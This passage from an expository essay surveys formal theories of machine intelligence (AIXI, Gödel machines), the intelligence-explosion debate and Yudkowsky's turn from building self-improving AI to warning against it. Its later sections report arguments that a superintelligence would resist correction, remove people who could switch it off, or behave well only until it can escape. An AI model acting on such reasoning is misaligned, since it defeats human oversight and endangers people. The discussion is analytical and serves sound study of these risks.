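| 2 bits | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2000 | 0.1 | 0.0250 |
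| 4 bits | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 0.6 | 0.0375 | 0.2 | 0.0125 |
| 7 bits | 1/128 ≈ 0.0078 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 1.0 | 0.0078 |
| Score | | | 0.2383 | | 0.0453 |

Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that remembers which action has brought the best reward after each observation, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even the most obvious pattern outside chess.

The formula does not depend on what goes on inside the agent. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program with its own thoughts and feelings, but Legg and Hutter count consciousness and emotion only where they measurably change performance. They would call even an impossibly large look-up table of answers intelligent if it did well enough. They also reject Wang's view that limited resources are part of what intelligence means. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller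 brain would not make us think it more intelligent.

### The best possible agent

In the example with three environments, no agent can score more than 0.3203, the sum of the weights. In the full formula, the weights add up to at most 1 and no environment gives a total reward above 1, so no agent can score above 1. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that no agent can reach 1, because one of the computable environments gives no reward whatever the agent does.

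The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. It starts by assuming it could be in any computable environment, and gives simpler environments higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer can run AIXI. AIXI needs the Kolmogorov complexity of each environment, which is the length of the shortest program that describes it. To find that program, a computer would have to rule out every shorter one. However long it waited, some of those would still be running, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter add that even if a computer could find these complexities, calculating future rewards would take far too long.

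However, computers can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with a look-up table that lists what AIXI would do in the first steps of every possible history. Because later rewards count for less and less, a long enough table scores almost as well as AIXI. But if the environment can send ten different signals, a table for only twenty steps needs about 10^20 entries. Leike and Hutter prove that such a table exists, but do not give a practical way to fill it in.

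The highest possible score does not guarantee success either. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. After a few rounds it is clear that "Yes" wins the note. At the thirteenth note, anyone who answers "Yes" gets shot. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, and only a very unintelligent player would survive by answering "No". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise notes that even an optimal reasoner would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

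AIXI also starts without any knowledge of the Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. "Most intelligent" here means best on average over all computable worlds, and an agent with less general ability can easily do better in ours. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank on the scale, but they thought humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

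### The choice of reference machine

The ranking also depends on the reference machine. Suppose someone rewrites the three-environment example in a programming language with a short command for the specialist's game. That game now has a complexity of 2 bits, and the environment that used to have 2 bits has 7. The agents behave as before, but the specialist now scores 0.2633 and the generalist 0.0688.

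Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That is negligible for many mathematical purposes, but here each bit halves or doubles a weight, so a difference of five bits changes it by a factor of 32. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple.

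Leike and Hutter found that the effect can be very large. They construct a reference machine that gives high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain fixed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and therefore never discovers that the penalty isn't real. If the policy predicts only one binary digit in three correctly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

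Some versions of AIXI therefore score almost as badly as possible when intelligence is measured with a different reference machine. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible with some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", but say it may still serve as a gold standard.

They concede that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. The obvious reply is to permit only natural machines, but there is no agreed test for naturalness. Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines mathematically and did not succeed. Another option is to require a short translation to and from a standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The objection does not remove the ceiling, since every reference machine has a highest score and an agent that reaches it, but that agent is the most intelligent only relative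 to the chosen machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a more basic objection. Critics who make it like the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor because the world might not be simple. They still need some other way to weight the environments, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally.

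### The Gödel machine

Hutter also defined a version of AIXI that a computer could run, which limits the length of the programs it considers and the time it gives each. At every step it may have to run all the programs that pass an initial check, and with a length limit of 100 bits there could be 10^30 of them. It can never improve this method because it has no way to change it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the same Swiss institute as Legg, wanted a machine without any fixed part. In *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), he named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had studied mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

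1. The makers load a computer with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. They also supply axioms, which describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever they know about the environment, and the machine's own starting code. A "utility function" states the goal, such as the total reward the machine can expect in its lifetime.
2. While the problem solver deals with the world, the searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. Each proposed rewrite of the machine's code needs a proof of one kind of theorem: that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is and searching on.
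3. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.
4. The new code carries on from there, and usually keeps some form of proof search.

Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, each rewrite is the best available relative to the machine's initial goal and search method. A proof that switching is better than continuing to search already accounts for every better rewrite that the searcher might find later.

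The rewrites can be small. Schmidhuber describes a machine whose fridge is empty at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to find the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry, and it can work out the details on the way. At the other extreme, a machine with a hundred years to live might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. A machine may even change its own goal, but only if it can prove that the new goal is better by the standard of the old one.

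Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some real improvements, even with unlimited computing power, because it cannot prove that they are improvements. With limited computing power, it must also ignore improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

The search is very slow at first. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that shrinks as the program gets longer. In a language with ten instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets one part in 10^20 of the time. If that program needs one second to write its proof, the search may take about 10^20 seconds, or three trillion years, to find the proof. The machine might first find a proof that lets it speed up the search, but that proof also has to be short enough to find.

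Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people adopt improvements without proof all the time, as when a doctor prescribes a drug because it worked in trials. The machine can reason about probabilities, so it doesn't have to be certain that a rewrite will succeed, but it still has to prove a theorem about the expected result. Nobody knows how to prove such a theorem about a change to a large neural network.

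Later researchers kept the self-modification but no longer required a proof. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is a program that writes code, including its own. In each round it picks earlier versions of itself from an archive, has them modify their own code, and tests the results on programming tasks. Its underlying language model stays fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also covers a Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version partly by how well its descendants perform. The name comes from Julian Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. These programs run, but without a proof nobody can be sure that a gain on the test tasks will carry over to other tasks.

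Neither kind of machine can improve itself past the limits of computation. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), if everything the machine uses comes from a fixed set of resources, then one ordinary program with the same resources could simulate the whole series of rewrites. A Gödel machine can prove that it has become better at its goal, but no rewrite will let it solve problems that are unsolvable with those resources. New information from outside could expand what it can do, which is one reason a machine that learns from the world may go further than one that only rewrites its code.

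### Whether speed and intelligence can grow without limit

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked what would actually grow if computing power grew without limit. He distinguished an intelligence explosion from an intelligence singularity, in which intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

The simplest argument for a singularity concerns speed, and Hutter credits it to Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI extends. Suppose that people take two years to double the speed of computers. Machines as capable as people would also need two years for the first doubling. They would then think twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, then three. These periods add up to four years, by which time speed would have doubled infinitely often. Hutter thought that the laws of physics would probably prevent this in the strict sense. (Whether self-improvement would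 accelerate at all is a separate dispute.)

Even unlimited computing speed might not produce unlimited intelligence. Hutter imagines a society of simulated people. If the computer runs the people and their surroundings at twice the speed, they notice nothing. As the speed keeps increasing, outsiders soon can't follow the society and may eventually be unable to tell it from noise. If the computer speeds up one person but not the surroundings, that person can think longer about each observation and so decide better. But the person is then thinking more and more about the same amount of information, and Hutter suspects that the benefit runs out.

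His clearest example of a ceiling on intelligence is noughts and crosses. The game has a best strategy, which a learning program can easily find, and nobody can play more intelligently than that, however fast they think. Chess also has a best strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but no computer can finish that search in practice, so chess programs can keep improving without reaching the maximum.

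A change of scale can make this improvement look infinite. If a chess program's score I has a maximum of 1, reporting 1/(1−I) instead changes 0.9 to 10, 0.99 to 100 and 0.999 to 1,000, and the figure grows without limit as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because the new one turns a tiny gain in strength into an enormous number.

Hutter did not think this settled the matter. The real world is much richer than chess, perhaps without limit, and a scale suited to it might have no top. Among agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference might decide which survive. Like Vinge, he observed that people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. He saw no good reason to think that evolution stopped near the top of the scale. He doubted that people are already almost as good at achieving their goals as anything could be, but could not rule it out.

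Hutter did not expect unmodified humans to do well in an intelligence explosion. If machines turned more and more matter into computers, people would have to compete with them for resources and could probably only flee. A person with an artificially enhanced brain might keep up, but the artificial part would do more and more of the thinking until the biological part was no longer needed.

He also suggested that a society at the edge of the singularity would resemble a society of AIXIs, so mathematicians could study it now. However, AIXI is defined to consider only computable environments, and an environment containing another AIXI is not computable. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans and colleagues show why AIXI therefore cannot represent other AIXIs, and extend the theory to agents that can reason about one another.

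An intelligence explosion could also stop well short of the best possible reasoning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns against assuming that it would end only at the limits of intelligence, because other ceilings might come first, and different explosions might end at different levels. Discussions of self-improvement sometimes make this assumption and then treat the resulting machine as perfectly rational. The speed of improvement could have a maximum too.

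### Physical limits

Physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy can do. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A computer that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second.

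Hutter cites estimates from Ray Kurzweil's work that put the human brain at 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. If we assume for this calculation that each operation erases a thousand bits, the gigawatt computer could match between 35 billion and 350 billion brains, many times the number of people alive. The estimate for the brain could be badly wrong, as the minority at Vinge's 1992 workshop suspected, and matching the brain's arithmetic does not by itself produce a mind. Landauer's bound is also not quite a final limit, because a computer that reversed its steps instead of erasing its intermediate results could in principle do more with the same energy.

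The physicist Seth Lloyd worked out a more basic limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. A system's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, as given by Einstein's formula, it would perform 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits. It would look like matter at a billion degrees, or in Lloyd's phrase "a small piece of the Big Bang", so it is not a practical design.

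Lloyd's figure is about 115 doublings above the higher estimate for the brain. At one doubling every year and a half, the rate Hutter gives for Moore's law, those doublings would take about 173 years. On Solomonoff's schedule they would take less than four years. Every doubling after that would need more matter, which is also limited. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same reasoning to the whole universe and calculates how many bits it has for computing and how many operations it could have performed since it began.

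A physical machine therefore cannot have literally unlimited intelligence if present physics is right. A finite amount of matter can store only so many bits and perform only so many operations in a given time, so it can handle only so many different situations. The supply of problems, however, is unlimited. For any machine, there are environments too complex for it, and Hutter notes that it is easy to design a game that the accessible universe could not play perfectly, even if all its matter were a computer. So an advocate can truthfully say that a mind would never run out of harder problems, but not that it could solve them all.

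The difference between no limit and a very high limit matters most to people who expect infinite growth, or who want a mind to keep growing forever, as Vinge thought an immortal mind must. It matters much less to a company that wants each system to be better than the last, because physical limits as distant as Lloyd's would not affect its plans. Intelligence may not keep rising with computing power all the way to those limits, however. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, more computing power can only bring an agent closer to a fixed maximum, and nobody knows how much closer to it than humans a machine could usefully get.

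### From the formula to DeepMind

Legg developed the formula further in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which he wrote under Hutter. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Hutter later joined the company. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which lists Legg as a DeepMind employee, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a version of the measure that could serve as a practical test. They argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers could not reliably measure their progress toward generally intelligent machines.

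One way to test an agent with the formula is to generate many random environments, run the agent in each, and weight its results by the environment's complexity. But an agent could do well in thousands of small random environments and still be unable to hold a conversation. When Legg and his colleagues at DeepMind later defined levels of AGI, they compared systems with people on tasks that people do.

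AIXI itself had only a small direct influence on working systems. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a scaled-down version that learned some simple games. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the AIXI framework as the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but acknowledges that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. Training agents by reward is older than the AIXI formula, and a laboratory can do it without any view on superintelligence.

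The closest connection with present systems is prediction. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it needs to store only what it failed to predict. In 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, reasoning that a program would need knowledge of the world to do it very well. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people about 1. They also noted a criticism of such tests, that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI.

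Large language models have since made that criticism look weaker, because companies first train these very general programs to predict text from the internet. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that this training is a limited approximation of the ideal predictor inside AIXI, and that the approximation improves as the models grow. More recent theory also suggests that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. This explanation came after the fact, since engineers did not need AIXI to build the models. It describes how the models might approach an ideal, but not how close they are to it.

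## Yudkowsky's institute: self-improving AI as a goal, then a warning

Schmidhuber worked out in theory what a self-improving machine would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, helped found an institute to build one. Within a few years he was warning that it could be disastrous, and he now thinks that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion inspired both the original plan and much of the warning. Whether that argument holds depends largely on how much each improvement in AI adds to its research ability.

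### From the Singularity to seed AI

As a teenager, Yudkowsky read a sentence by Vinge about history reaching a point beyond human understanding. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled thinking first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

In November 1996, aged 17, Yudkowsky announced two web pages in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. "Staring Into The Singularity" argued that nobody could usefully discuss life after the Singularity, because people cannot comprehend beings smarter than themselves. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He wanted smarter-than-human minds, and the page was more about reaching them than about any particular machine.

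The second page was about improving human brains. In it, Yudkowsky proposed a "law" that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, since evolution would otherwise probably have made the change already. He still included a practical guide to enhancing intelligence with the technology available at the time.

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky listed the technologies, effort and money he thought the project required, and proposed an institution to carry it out. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The couple also funded it. When the institute became a tax-exempt charity, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement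 the Singularity".

The institute planned to do this with a "seed AI", which he defined in the same announcement as AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. A seed AI does not have to be very intelligent at first, but its makers would need to give it some programming skill and enough knowledge of its own design to know what each part is for. It would find a weakness in its code, write a better version and test it. The improved program would then look for the next weakness with slightly more ability.

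People cannot do this to themselves because they cannot read or edit their own neurons. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, whereas a seed AI, like a human programmer, could act on good evidence. The institute never built a seed AI. Its project depended more on achieving its ambition than Goertzel's did, because a program built mainly to improve itself has little use if it never gets far.

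### Friendly AI

In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused work on his design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to write a short companion paper on making such a machine benevolent. Eight months later, Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that the companion paper had reached 740 kilobytes, while the rest of the design took up 360. The companion paper became the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which opens by defining the goal of AI research as understanding intelligence and creating "a human-equivalent or transhuman mind". He added that it was a further question whether this mind would benefit the world.

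Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI that would treat its goals as its best estimate of what it ought to do, and its programmers' statements as evidence about that. If the programmers instead wrote in a final goal, the AI would have a reason to resist correction, because a corrected AI would do less to achieve that goal. If they told Yudkowsky's proposed AI to cure diseases, and later explained that they meant only with the patients' consent, it would treat the explanation as evidence of what its goal had been all along. Its goals would also include making its successors friendly, so it would preserve that goal through each rewrite.

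This left open what the AI should aim for. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that it should work out what humanity would choose if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. A helpful AI would see that he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way, but much further, and act where the results agreed.

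By this stage Yudkowsky was asking for a superintelligence that would carry out what humanity would wish for on reflection. He called this an "initial dynamic", the first process to run, which could then replace itself with something better. He did not explain how to compute those wishes, and he could not show that people's idealised wishes would converge. Someone's wiser self might even want things that the present person would hate.

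### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The focus on a small seed came from Good's 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument started with a machine already far beyond human ability.

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers began instead with human-level AI and spelled out the steps. With the conditions written out as separate premises, the argument is:

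1. People will build a machine at least as good as the best human researchers at designing AI.
2. A machine at that level, once slightly improved, can design a machine better than itself.
3. Each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis.
4. Nothing stops the process, such as a limit on intelligence, a shortage of some resource, a catastrophe or a decision to stop.
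5. Therefore, the series of machines will go far beyond human intelligence.

Chalmers set the target at a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades more to reach that target. His slower timeline is therefore easier to defend than the sudden jump Yudkowsky expected, in which one project's AI might overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours.

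### Objections to the premises

Yudkowsky's best-known critics mostly accept the first premise. Robin Hanson, the economist who debated him in 2008, expected machines to reach human abilities, most likely through detailed copies of human brains. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. AI companies now report how much of their own research they have automated, which makes the premise easier to believe than it was in 1965.

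Hanson disputed the second premise, arguing that a single machine does not improve alone. His example was Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools partly in order to build better tools. The tools were good and spread through the economy, but Engelbart's team did not pull ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought progress comes mostly from many small innovations in many places, so a leading project would buy from others and lose its secrets to them. He did expect the world economy to speed up drastically, doubling in weeks or months, but he thought much of the world would share in the growth.

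Yudkowsky replied by pointing to human evolution. A human brain is only about three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar general design, yet chimpanzees do not do science, even slowly. He concluded that a fairly small improvement in design can produce abilities that no amount of trade among less intelligent minds would. Hanson answered that the decisive human ability was copying and accumulating other people's ideas, which supports his emphasis on sharing.

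Later events have given both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than all earlier Go programs by playing against itself for about 40 days, without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a simple, powerful method can beat accumulated human knowledge very quickly. But several companies have stayed close to one another in developing large language models, as Hanson would have predicted.

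Thorstad mainly criticizes the third premise. He points out that good ideas usually become harder to find. For example, doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs' ratings rose roughly linearly over decades in which computing power grew exponentially.

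Chalmers expected increasing returns. He noted that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is small on a scale that includes mice, yet Turing helped invent the computer. The comparison gives his view some support, but one gifted person's success at the start of a new field is weak evidence about what the hundredth generation of machines could achieve in an old one.

Yudkowsky's better reply about chips was that the engineers who kept Moore's law going had human brains that ran at the same speed throughout. If they had run on the chips they designed, every doubling would have made them faster. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* accordingly identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much new thinking ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Thorstad could accept that this is the right question and still say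 that nobody has shown the returns are high enough.

Objections to the fourth premise go back to the 1990s. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, on Hanson's website, argued from physics that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, because nothing works perfectly. Ultimate physical limits are too distant to support the objection much, and Thorstad puts more weight on bottlenecks. If research needs both thinking and experiments, faster thinking will eventually leave the machines waiting for experimental results.

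The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked how easily researchers can replace the computing power that AI companies use for experiments, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a laboratory has one unit of researchers and one of computing power, equally important, and produces one unit of research. If it gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more computing power, its output rises about thirtyfold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, its output does not quite double, and even infinitely many researchers could only double it.

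Whitfill and Wu used data on four companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers could readily replace computing power. They could in one version of the model, but not in the version that accounted for the growing cost of experiments on the largest models. The available data did not settle which version was right.

### What happens when the gains grow or shrink

The third premise is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose the best human researchers have an ability of 100 and the first machine is 10 per cent better. Each machine then designs the next, and every generation takes the same time. The table shows three versions of this loop. In the first, each percentage gain is a tenth larger than the last (10, 11, 12.1 and so on). In the second, every gain is 10 per cent. In the third, each gain is a fifth smaller than the last (10, 8, 6.4 and so on).

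| Generations | Gains grow | Gains stay equal | Gains shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 178 | 161 | 138 |
| 10 | 436 | 259 | 154 |
| 20 | 13,436 | 673 | 162 |

The three loops look alike for the first few generations, so early progress would not show which one was under way. Only the first accelerates. The second, which corresponds to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, improves at a steady rate but still leaves people far behind eventually. The third never passes 163. If its gains shrank more slowly, ability could rise forever, at an ever slower pace.

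In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a loop that feeds on itself would probably either peter out or explode, because a middle course would require an exactly balanced rate of return, which would be a coincidence. Economists likewise call the balanced case a knife-edge. But the argument gives no reason to expect the loop to explode rather than peter out, and a loop could also speed up for a while and then run into a bottleneck.

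### The evidence in 2026

By 2026 researchers could roughly quantify this loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI could keep up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They point out that the intelligence explosion Good said would "unquestionably" follow is not certain, because research may bring diminishing returns and some necessary input may run short.

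Their calculation follows the loop round once, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for the results of AI models on many tests:

1. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability. This efficiency has been tripling each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled. So tripling the effort buys about a tripling in efficiency.
2. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score, judging by how scores have risen with computing power.
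3. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must in turn triple research effort. That requires each point to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured the figure directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, seven more points would raise research effort less than twofold, but the loop needs a threefold rise.

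Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, and the latest models may give a larger gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration may be confined to tasks that a computer can check easily, or may end quickly. If software already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its possible speed, for example, AI can at most double its efficiency.

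In a July note on the paper, two people who co-wrote it, both at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, said that none of the reasons to expect an acceleration to fade was overwhelming. They could not rule out a rapid, extended one.

Other estimates differ on how far away the threshold is. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built a model in which AI must both learn to do more research tasks and become cheaper to run on the tasks it already does, and neither kind of progress can make up for the other. He found that the first was probably fast enough and the second was close to the threshold. Across many runs with different plausible values, an explosion occurred in 49 per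 cent of cases. That percentage depends on the model as well as the data, so it is not a forecast to rely on directly.

A later METR report used Anthropic's unpublished data. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. However, an AI-driven acceleration need not be self-sustaining if the company is also adding computers and staff. Outsiders cannot check much of this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

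Despite this uncertainty, prominent researchers now treat Good's argument as a matter for governments. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned that the process could compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They reason that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that companies could run enough copies of an AI researcher to match millions more.

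They say preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. The Greek news site InfoCom, in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), reports that they also say these obstacles, along with hardware limits, might prevent an explosion. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity. Their main claim is that the possibility is serious enough to prepare for, which is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop probably does not sustain itself yet. Millions of copies might achieve much less than one would expect from their number if they had to share the same computers for experiments.

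### Why Yudkowsky turned against building it

In autobiographical essays from 2008, Yudkowsky recalled that he had once believed a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what was right and do it. He therefore thought the safest policy was to build a superintelligence quickly and let it take care of the rest. He gave up that belief when he concluded that a machine can be excellent at achieving goals whatever the goals are. The 1996 slogan reflects the earlier belief, and *Creating Friendly AI* came from his doubts about it.

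The institute's stated purpose changed accordingly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In late 2012 it sold its name and its annual conference to Singularity University, a company that ran courses on new technology, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On his website, Yudkowsky told readers to "forget the word" Singularity, which had acquired "unsavory connotations".

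MIRI now did mathematics, some of it about the self-improving AI it had once hoped to build. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an AI that will build a successor only if it can prove the successor's reasoning trustworthy. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true, so the AI cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does. It can approve one with a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Later work found partial solutions. At the end of 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the main research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

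By then companies were building AI by another method, which Yudkowsky thought much more dangerous than the one he had planned. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a large neural network until its outputs score well. They do not write its goals, and many different inner goals could produce the same good outputs during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People acquired a taste for sweet food and for sex, then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

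Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with similarly unintended goals. Even without hating anyone, it would use the materials and energy that people need to live, and it would have a reason to remove people who might switch it off or build a rival. Engineers usually learn from disasters, but nobody would survive this one to try again. The claim covers AI made with anything like present techniques and understanding, so they could still think that someone might build a safe superintelligence one day. In the meantime, they want governments to stop the work everywhere.

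Good seems to have changed his mind in a similar way. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that, in a 1998 autobiographical note, Good suspected that the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over.

### Critics of the reversal

Goertzel, an early critic, had served as the institute's director of research. In an October 2010 blog post about the institute's "Scary Idea", he said he had never seen a rigorous argument that an AGI without provably benevolent goals would almost certainly destroy humanity. He expected researchers to learn about machine ethics by building AGIs with the abilities of a young child and studying them. His own project took this approach, so he had an interest in defending it.

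Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, made a related point in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He agreed that people must succeed the first time they build an AI that could take over, but he thought they could learn useful things from earlier failures, and he expected weaker AIs to help with the research. The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book, objected to the comparison with evolution because AI developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately test their systems, change the training and try to look inside them.

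Yudkowsky answers that tests on weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, because an AI too weak to escape has a reason to behave well whether or not it shares its makers' goals. The speed of improvement matters to this disagreement. If AI improved as in the second column of the table, researchers would have many similar generations to compare, but if it improved as in the first, the last AI they could safely study might be very unlike the next one. The evidence from 2026 therefore bears on how well Christiano's plan could work, but does not show whether a superintelligence would have hostile or harmless goals.

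Others complain that the warnings had the opposite effect. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it. Yudkowsky has said he regrets this.

### The hopes he kept

Yudkowsky gave up his plan for reaching the transhumanist future but still wanted that future. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked "Will eternal life be boring?" and whether each extra unit of fun would need exponentially more intelligence. Like Vinge, he thought that a very long life is worth having only if the mind can grow, and in a longer series of essays he argued that the supply of worthwhile experiences is very large. On the website where he dropped the word "Singularity", he still expected technology to "break the upper bound on intelligence".

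In a January 2024 account of its strategy, MIRI reported that Yudkowsky and Soares think people at their current level of ability should not try to make a superintelligence safe. They would rather people first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by uploading, and leave the problem to the smarter humans who result. Yudkowsky's second web page of 1996 was also about enhancing human intelligence.

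## Merging with machines or being succeeded by them

MIRI's leaders hope that people will make themselves smarter before anyone builds a superintelligence. Among those who expect the machines to arrive first, some want humans to merge with them, through brain implants or uploading, and so share in the new intelligence. Others say that machines will succeed humans, and that people should accept this or even take pride in it. Both groups foresee a world that people of the present kind no longer run, but only a merger requires that some of the minds in charge were once human.

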